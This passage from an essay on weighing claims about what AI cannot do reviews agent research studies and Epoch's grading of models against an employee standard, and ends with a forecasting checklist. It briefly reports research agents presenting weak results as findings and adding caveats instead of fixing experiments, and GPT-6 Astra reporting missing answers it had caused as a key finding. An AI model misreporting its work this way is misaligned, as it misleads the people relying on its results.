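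Their main evidence is a study they carried out with others, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

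The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers criticised the work in every round, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, tried one of the questions and failed in much the same ways.

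Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The conditions weren't matched either, because the human authors had worked on their questions for months. A good researcher from a neighbouring field might also fail to write a publishable paper in six days, but she probably wouldn't stop early with half her budget left and a paper she knew wasn't good enough.

#### Marking AI like an employee

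The research group Epoch AI compared models with the standard it sets for its own staff. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got one attempt, no human help, and roughly the information a new employee would get. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

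*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

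Epoch graded six models again in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The benchmark results therefore did not reflect the 17-point difference on real work, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' distinction.

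An average score of 82% is compatible with no passes, because a report with one serious mistake still needs someone to find and fix it. But human drafts often need fixing too. A useful comparison would be how new employees score on the same tasks with one attempt and nobody to ask. Epoch made one comparison of this kind in November, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

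This claim passes the human substitution test better than the other two. People plan experiments and write publishable papers, and there is evidence that the models tested could not do so reliably. The evidence would be stronger if people and models had been tested under the same conditions.

#### Is the gap growing?

Showing that a gap is growing, and not just that it exists, requires measurements from at least two dates. The result may also depend on how one measures the gap. If scores on checkable tasks rose from 50 to 90 while scores on open-ended tasks rose from 10 to 40, the gap would have grown by ten points even though the open-ended score had quadrupled. Once the checkable score reached 100, any further gain on open-ended tasks would shrink the gap.

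Performance on open-ended work is improving. Epoch's top score rose from 65% to 82% in a month, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional did. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, partly because the newer agents had better software around them. That rise took eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

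The claim also does not cover every long and messy job. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed human help once, after forgetting where it had stored some login details.

How much the November results should change a belief depends on the date the belief is about. They are a good reason to have a person check an AI's research plans in early 2027. They are weak evidence about 2031 by themselves, because models would probably have failed in 2026 even if they are going to meet Epoch's standard in 2029. The trend is better evidence about 2031, and it shows rapid progress, unlike the haircut trials, where the robots hardly improved. Suppose someone starts out 40% confident that AI will still fall short in five years, and judges such rapid progress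 to be half as likely if AI will fall short as if it won't. The odds go from 2/3 to 1/3, and the person's confidence falls to 25%.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models, so they may themselves report that their claim is out of date.

### A checklist

1. **Write the claim down.** Include what machines supposedly cannot do, which machines it covers and until when.
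2. **Decide whether any performance would count against it.** If none would, it may still matter, but leave your forecasts alone.
3. **Put a person in the machine's place.** If the argument would rule out people too, ignore the argument and keep your present belief.
4. **If the author exempts people, look for the evidence.** It should show that people have the difference, that machines lack it and that the ability depends on it.
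5. **If the evidence is a failure, check the conditions.** Find out which model failed and when, and how people do under matched conditions.
6. **Choose a starting belief.** Use similar claims over a similar number of years, and avoid 0% and 100%.
7. **Estimate the likelihood ratio and update.** Ask how much likelier the evidence is if the limit will last until your date, and don't count the same evidence twice.
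8. **Note what would change your mind.** Put a date next to it, and look again then.
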